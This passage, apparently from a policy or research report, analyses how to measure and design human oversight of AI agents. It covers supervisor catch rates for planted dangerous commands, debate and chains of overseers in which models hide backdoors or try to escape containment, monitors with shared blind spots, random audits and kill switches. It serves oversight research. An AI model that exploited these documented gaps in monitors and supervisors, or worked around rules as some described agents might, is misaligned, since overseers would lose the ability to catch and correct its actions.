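The five-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 came from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR's "time horizon" is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a statistical critique, describes the 228 software tasks behind the estimates. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* states that the figure does not mean how long agents can act autonomously.

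Time horizons measure capability, and only imprecisely. METR (2026) puts the error at roughly a factor of two in each direction, and more for recent models. Horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. The larger problem is that horizons don't measure what an agent is allowed to do. GPT-4's horizon is about four minutes, but a company could still have given GPT-4 control of a payment account and left it running for a month.

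Staffing ratios reflect actual use, but they depend more on the staff than on the agents. If a company dismisses half its supervisors, the number of agents per person doubles, although nobody has changed what the agents may decide. The ratio also leaves out other helpers, such as the crew that changed the swarm's batteries at Fort Campbell.

Intervention rates come closest to measuring what people do, but the robotaxi companies unfortunately would not disclose theirs. The rates also depend heavily on the unit. Someone who interrupts an agent once an hour interrupts 1.7 percent of turns if each lasts a minute and 17 percent if each lasts ten minutes. A company could report either a rise or a fall in oversight by choosing whether to count interruptions per turn or per hour.

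### A measure for each kind of decision

A better measure would keep the nine kinds of decision separate. For a sample of each kind, it would record who proposed the decision, who made it, whether that person had enough time and information, and how often they changed the outcome. An average over all decisions would hide the important ones, because an agent may take thousands of routine steps for every irreversible act.

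Who proposed a decision matters because a person choosing between two approaches cannot pick a third that the agent left out. The record of who decided should name whatever determined the outcome, which may be a classifier, another agent or a deadline that passed without an answer.

The time a supervisor had for a decision is fairly easy to measure by logging how many seconds the request was open and how many others were waiting. The information they had is harder to measure. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, found that people missed small but important errors when a display listed an agent's steps at length, so showing more information is not enough. One test is to give the same screen to a rested expert with no other work. If the expert also misses the problem, the screen is inadequate. *From Language Models to World-Acting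 Systems* (2026) notes that someone who approves a high-level plan cannot catch an error in the details of a later command, however carefully they read the plan.

A count of how often human intervention changes the outcome should also record whether each change made it better or worse. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) defines effective oversight by whether it reduces harm, including harm that the human intervention itself causes. The remote assistant who told a Waymo car that a school bus had no active signals made the outcome worse.

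Applied to Claude Code with the figures that Anthropic has published, the measure gives a different answer for each kind of decision.

| Kind of decision | Who proposes | Who decides | Time and information | How often the person changes the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plans | Agent | User | No deadline; the plan explains the method | Users reject 39% |
| Routine steps, manual approval | Agent | User | No deadline, but many requests, often showing only a command | Users reject 3% |
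| Routine steps, automatic review | Agent | Mostly the classifier | The user seldom sees the request | Unknown |
| Irreversible acts, manual approval | Agent | User | As for routine steps | Testers refused 13.6% of planted dangerous commands |

The last row shows how far effective control can fall short of nominal control. Suppose agents propose 1,000 actions, five of them dangerous, and a person approves or refuses every one, so human control is nominally complete. At a 13.6 percent catch rate, the person stops an average of 5 × 0.136 = 0.68 dangerous actions, and more than four go ahead. If the catches are independent, there is a 48 percent chance (0.864⁵) that the person stops none. At the 5 percent catch rate that testers fell to after 50 or more prompts, that chance is 77 percent.

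Now suppose software passes only 20 of the 1,000 actions to a person, including four of the five dangerous ones, and that the person, with time to study them, catches 80 percent of the dangerous ones they see. The person now decides 2 percent of the actions instead of all of them, but stops 3.2 dangerous ones on average instead of 0.68. The 80 percent is an assumption that a team would have to test. The share of dangerous actions a person stops is the share that reaches them multiplied by the share of those they catch, and an approval count gives only the first.

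### Good agents or absent supervisors?

A supervisor who rarely intervenes may have good agents or may be missing dangerous actions, and the intervention rate alone cannot distinguish the two. In the same example, a perfect supervisor would refuse the five dangerous actions and approve 99.5 percent of the total. A supervisor who caught only 13.6 percent of the dangerous actions, and refused nothing harmless, would approve about 99.9 percent, a difference hardly anyone would notice on a dashboard.

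The share of an agent's code that developers keep is just as ambiguous. Baumann and colleagues found that developers kept 65 percent of the agent's lines when it wrote nearly all the code, compared with 56 percent when they shared the writing. They note that the code could have been better or that developers could have checked it less carefully. A security scanner found about three times as many new vulnerabilities per line in the code that agents wrote nearly alone, so better code probably doesn't explain the difference by itself, although the projects may also have differed.

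Planted test cases can separate the two explanations because the evaluator knows the right answer. The evaluator puts a fault into the supervisor's ordinary work and records whether the supervisor catches it.

| | Catches most planted faults | Misses most planted faults |
|---|---|---|
| Rarely intervenes in real work | The agents are probably good | The supervisor is probably not checking; the agents' quality is unknown |
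| Often intervenes in real work | The supervisor is alert and the agents need correcting | The interventions are probably about something else, such as speed or taste |

A few planted faults are enough to reveal the worst supervision. Someone who catches 80 percent of them would miss five in a row about three times in 10,000, while someone who catches 13.6 percent would do so nearly half the time. Distinguishing a catch rate of 70 percent from one of 80 percent would take far more faults.

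Asking supervisors how well they checked is a poor alternative. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people each completed six Python tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a fault that the available checks didn't catch. The researchers had warned participants that those checks covered only basic functionality. Participants found and fixed the fault in 28 of 71 such tasks. In 79 percent of the tasks where they missed it, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

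Activity was not a reliable guide either. Participants who resolved a fault went without typing for 62 percent of the task, possibly because they were reading and thinking, compared with 43 percent for those who missed it. A company that counted keystrokes might therefore have rated its best reviewers as the least engaged. Those who resolved a fault also spent longer on the task, 10.8 minutes against 5.8, but some of that time must have gone into the repair.

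The experiment also shows that a test's design can easily affect its result. Catch rates ranged from 8 percent on one task to 75 percent on another, so scores are comparable only when the planted faults are equally hard to find. The rate rose from 28 percent in the first round to 51 percent in the second, after participants had seen their results. Feedback may have helped them, but people who expect planted faults may also look more carefully than they otherwise would.

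A fair test of a supervisor would keep planted faults rare and make some of them subtle. It would also include harmless requests that look alarming, since a supervisor who refused everything would otherwise get a perfect score. Changing only the text of a request, as Anthropic does, keeps the test safe because approving the request then has no effect.

Planting faults tests the supervisor, so a company still needs a separate check on the agents. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends auditing a sample of cases where a person agreed with the machine. If careful auditors find no bad actions in a random sample of 1,000 approved actions, the true rate among approved actions is probably below three in 1,000, though not necessarily zero. Both methods can miss kinds of failure that nobody has thought to plant or look for.

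## What the cases imply for designing scalable oversight

A company that tests its supervisors with planted faults may find that they miss most of the faults. It can then help supervisors judge each case better, or send them fewer, better-chosen cases. Research on scalable oversight, the supervision of AI work that people cannot check directly, has concentrated on improving judgement. Choosing the right cases matters at least as much, because someone supervising 100 agents has time for only about 20 decisions an hour.

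### Helping people judge work they could not check alone

In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) tried a very simple form of AI-assisted review, letting people chat with an unreliable language model while answering hard questions. These people did substantially better than the model alone, and better than they had without help. *Confirmation bias* (2025) lists several more elaborate methods, including debate and self-critique, in which a model looks for flaws in its own answer.

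In a debate, two models argue opposite sides and a less capable judge decides which is right. The hope is that each debater will expose the other's errors. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) tested this with questions about ten scientific and technological discoveries, and recorded the judges' prior beliefs so that existing knowledge would not count as a benefit of debate. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. The paper also reports that the benefit carried over to related subtopics, where accuracy rose from 50.6 to 58.4 percent, but with a p-value of 1.0, that gain has no statistical support. When weaker language models judged, debate helped in some settings, lowered accuracy in others, and made no clear difference in most.

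Even after a debate, the human judges were wrong more than 40 percent of the time, and a debate takes a while to read. Most research on scalable oversight examines whether a judge can reach the right verdict on a given case, and seldom which decisions should go to a person or how many that person can make in an afternoon. Many methods break a hard question into easier parts. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) points out that these methods assume one person can judge each part clearly and correctly, although experts may disagree about some of the parts too.

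### Chains of overseers

Another approach is to have a trusted model supervise a somewhat stronger one, which then supervises a stronger one still. Engels, Baek and colleagues estimated how often such a chain would work in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025). They had language models play four games in which one side oversees and the other tries to defeat the oversight. They rated each model in both roles with the Elo system from chess, in which a player 400 points ahead should win about ten games in eleven. They measured general ability by the models' ratings on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers.

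| Game | What the overseer had to do | Estimated success of a chain when the target is 400 points more capable |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Identify one hidden opponent among six players | 13.5% |
| Debate | Decide which debater is right | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice a hidden fault in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Contain an AI in a simulated company | 9.4% |

Debate's result of 51.7 percent is barely better than guessing, although it is far higher than the results for the other three games and *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites debate as the most successful of the four. Engels and colleagues note that a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time, whereas a random player almost never wins the other games.

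A chain of overseers helps when overseeing is easier than escaping oversight. Suppose an overseer has a 600-point advantage over an equally capable opponent, but the system it must supervise is 800 points more capable than it is. Overseeing that system directly leaves the overseer 200 points behind, with a 24 percent chance of success. In a chain of four steps, each overseer supervises a system only 200 points more capable and is 400 points ahead, which gives a 91 percent chance of success at each step. All four steps must succeed, so the chain's chance of success is 0.91⁴, or about 68 percent. Adding a step makes every step easier but creates another chance to fail.

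The games also differed in which side gained more from greater ability. In Debate, greater ability helped judges but not debaters. In Backdoor Code, it helped the side hiding the fault more, mainly because stronger models more often produced a fault that worked. Their working faults were no harder to detect than those of weaker models.

Engels and colleagues played out only single steps, and calculated the results for chains by assuming that each step succeeds or fails independently, but one bad overseer early in a chain could affect every later one. They also told the models to act deceptively instead of training them to, and the hidden faults were often obvious to people. No person acted as overseer in any of the games, so the percentages don't measure what a human at the end of the chain would have caught.

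### What one person's attention can cover

A supervisor who stays within the 70 percent limit on busy time can work 42 minutes of each hour, which is enough for 21 two-minute decisions. With 100 agents, each agent gets one decision roughly every five hours.

| How the supervisor spends the 42 minutes | Decisions per hour | Time between answers for each of 100 agents |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds per decision | 84 | 1.2 hours |
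| Two minutes per decision | 21 | 4.8 hours |
| Ten minutes per decision | 4.2 | 24 hours |
| Four minutes per batch of ten similar questions | 10.5, answering 105 questions | 57 minutes |

Batching is the only option in the table that gives agents quick answers without rushing the supervisor. It works if the ten questions are alike. If nine concern test copies and one concerns a live database, an answer that is harmless for the test copies may be disastrous for the live database.

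Ten minutes is a reasonable time for a serious decision, but at that rate each agent waits three eight-hour working days between answers. Having people review only irreversible acts does not solve this either. If 0.8 percent of actions are irreversible, as Anthropic found, 100 agents taking 100 actions an hour each would produce 80 irreversible acts an hour, nearly four times what the supervisor can consider at two minutes each. Either a standing limit has to cover some of these acts, or the agents have to make fewer irreversible changes, for example by keeping copies.

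These averages also assume that questions arrive separately. If a shared service fails and 30 agents ask for help at once, the supervisor needs an hour to answer them and can't help the other 70 agents during that time. Software can prevent this by combining the questions into one. The situation is worse if the agents do not ask for help. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, a primer based on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, warn that agents move fast and can act across many systems, so a small mistake can cascade through a workflow.

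### Approving plans and limits instead of steps

The coding-agent figures support having supervisors approve plans rather than individual commands, since users reject plans far more often. Reviewing plans still takes a lot of time. At ten minutes a plan, a supervisor who did nothing else in an eight-hour day could approve one plan each for 48 agents. Setting a limit takes less time, because the supervisor does it once for all the agents.

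Setting one limit for many agents saves the supervisor work, but a bad limit repeats the same mistake for every agent it covers, unlike the approval of a single bad command. Patriot's overly broad criteria were an example.

People also leave limits out of their instructions, as the tests of ambiguous coding tasks showed. A practical remedy is to have an agent list, before it starts, what it believes it may change and who owns it. The supervisor can correct a wrong assumption on a list more easily than think of a missing rule unprompted, but any assumption the agent doesn't list will still go uncorrected.

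Finally, the agent may depart from the plan. Software can compare the agent's actions with the plan and request a new approval when they differ. But if plans change twice on average, the supervisor must give three approvals per plan instead of one, and can oversee 11 agents instead of 33.

### Escalation by the agent or an AI monitor

An agent that recognises its own uncertainty needs no attention from the supervisor until it asks a question. Anthropic trains Claude to ask about ambiguous tasks, and found that Claude Code asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments, according to the company, and an agent that is confident but wrong will not ask at all.

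A separate AI monitor can catch some of those cases. Automatic review in coding agents already works this way, and *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) applies the same idea to judging models' answers. Its judge accepts a verdict when its confidence is high and escalates when its confidence is low. This is one of the few lines of work that deals directly with which verdicts to escalate. But the judge made some errors with high confidence, some on pairs of answers with misleading style, and the paper advises against leaving consequential decisions to any automated judge alone.

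False alarms limit what a monitor can pass on. Suppose ten of the 10,000 actions agents take in an hour are dangerous. A monitor that catches nine of them and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest will send the supervisor 109 requests, which is more than five hours' work. Only one request in twelve will involve a dangerous action, so the supervisor will also learn to expect harmless ones. To stay within 21 decisions an hour, the monitor would have to flag no more than about 0.1 percent of harmless actions. Making it less sensitive would reduce false alarms to that level, but it would also miss more dangerous actions.

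*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) combines methods that make an agent act cautiously with conformal techniques, statistical methods that use past cases to set a threshold that should keep errors below a chosen rate. The combination offers formal guarantees for deployed agents. These guarantees generally depend on new cases resembling the old ones, which is hard to ensure when agents keep getting new tools and tasks.

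### Who checks a monitor with the same blind spots?

A monitor built on the same model as the agent may make the same mistakes. If both take "old files" to include a colleague's files, the monitor will approve deleting them for the same reason the agent proposed it. Two checks that each miss 10 percent of dangerous actions will together miss only 1 percent if their errors are independent, but still 10 percent if they miss the same actions.

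People and models can share blind spots too. In Anthropic's experiment with planted commands, the testers refused 15 percent of the commands the classifier blocked, but only 5 percent of those it missed. Some commands were probably hard for both the testers and the classifier to recognise. Multiplying the two miss rates would therefore have underestimated how often both missed a command. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* describes similar correlated uncertainty in the outputs of AI-run research, where several findings that agree may all depend on the same misjudgement.

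Using another developer's model as the monitor should help, as long as the two companies did not train on mostly the same data. Giving the monitor different information may help more. A monitor that can look up who owns a file might stop the deletion even if it interprets "old files" the same way the agent does.

Adding a second monitor to check the first leaves open who checks the second. At some point a person has to examine actions that the monitors approved, and the monitors must not choose which ones, because they would leave out the cases they cannot recognise.

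### Random audits

Drawing actions at random meets that condition, but finding rare faults this way takes many checks. If a share p of actions is faulty, the chance of finding at least one fault in n reliable checks is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For a fault that occurs once in 1,000 actions, a 95 percent chance of finding at least one takes about 3,000 checks. At 21 checks an hour, that is 143 hours, or about three and a half working weeks. Over 143 hours, the 100 agents in the example would take 1.4 million actions, about 1,400 of them faulty.

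The audit takes even longer if the auditor can miss a fault. If the auditor recognises 50 percent of faults, the number of checks doubles to about 6,000. If the auditor recognises only 13.6 percent, the rate at which Anthropic's testers refused dangerous commands, the number rises to about 22,000.

Auditors should draw single actions from across all the sessions, then read as much of the surrounding session as each one needs, because an action often makes little sense without the ones before it. Reading thirty whole sessions of 100 actions each does not amount to 3,000 independent checks. If all the faults are in one session out of every hundred, a sample of thirty sessions has only a 26 percent chance of including a faulty one.

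Audits are much better at finding common faults than rare ones. Finding a fault that affects one action in 50 takes about 150 checks, or seven hours. The supervisor can often correct such a fault for every agent at once by changing their instructions, as Sumner did in the Bun port. For rare and serious faults, a company can audit irreversible actions more heavily than routine ones, if it can tell them apart. In either case, the audit comes after the action, so it can only prevent later deletions.

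### A stop that needs no diagnosis

Knight Capital's losses grew while its staff looked for the cause. A control like a trading firm's kill function would let a supervisor halt all the agents before anyone knows the cause, based only on a symptom such as total spending above a set amount or an unusual number of deletions in a minute.

If pausing the agents costs $500 and would prevent $50,000 in damage from a real fault, pausing is worthwhile whenever the chance of a fault is above 1 percent. A supervisor who follows this rule might find no fault after most pauses and still save the company money. But if managers treat each false alarm as a mistake, supervisors will start waiting until they are sure there is a fault, and the pause control will fail.

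Pausing can also fail technically if agents stop halfway through a change. They therefore need to work in steps that each leave the system in a working state, so that a pause can normally take effect at the end of a step. For emergencies, the supervisor also needs a way to cut off the agents' access immediately. This control should sit outside the agents so that it works whether or not they comply. Because nobody may be watching for the symptom, the same thresholds should also be able to trigger a pause automatically, with a person deciding when to restart.

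### The dispute over rules

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them in use. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop the system. The high-risk category includes systems that judge whether people are creditworthy, but many coding agents will fall outside it.

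These duties do not apply yet. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* (2025) lists Article 14 among the requirements the European Commission proposed to postpone. *Did the Digital Omnibus delay the EU AI Act?* reports that the amending regulation came into force on 27 July 2026 and moved the high-risk deadlines back by 16 months for some systems and 12 for others. Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products.

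Article 14 may produce oversight in name only. It sets no minimum time for a decision and no maximum number of systems per person, and telling overseers about automation bias does not give them time to resist it. For some biometric identifications, the Act requires two people to confirm a match, but both may rely on the same misleading image. The word "effectively" arguably lets regulators demand evidence that oversight works, such as how many planted faults a company's overseers catch. Nobody will know whether regulators will demand such evidence until the duties apply.

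Microsoft would build human control into the models themselves. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) reports that on 14 September 2026 the company released a 37-page draft of Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, which will guide the development of its models from 2027. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, described it to Reuters as a constitution of sorts (Deccan Chronicle, *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control*, 2026). THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) reports that the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Under the draft, models must accept shutdown and must fail a task rather than work around a rule.

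The wrong answer about the school bus showed that a model that accepts control is only as safe as the person using it. Putting human control first also does not settle how 100 obedient agents should share 21 decisions an hour. The draft's approach is easier to defend for stopping than for approving, because a failed task can usually be retried, whereas an agent that works around a rule may do irreversible damage.

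Anthropic argues that rules requiring people to approve every action "will create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". It wants policymakers to ask whether people can monitor agents and intervene effectively. The attention budget supports the objection to such rules, since nobody can properly approve 10,000 actions an hour.

The second part is open to a stronger objection. An inspector can check whether someone approved an action, but it is much harder to verify that someone was "in a position to intervene", and a company that sells agents gains from a standard it can easily claim to meet. Anthropic's evidence also comes mostly from software, which the company acknowledges is unusually easy to supervise because people can test and compare the results before release. Where checking an agent's work takes as much expertise as doing it, a supervisor may not recognise when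 to intervene. Even if people should not have to approve every action, a rule could still require a person's approval for a short list of irreversible acts. It could also limit how many of these requests one person may receive in an hour and require the company to test how many bad ones that person refuses.
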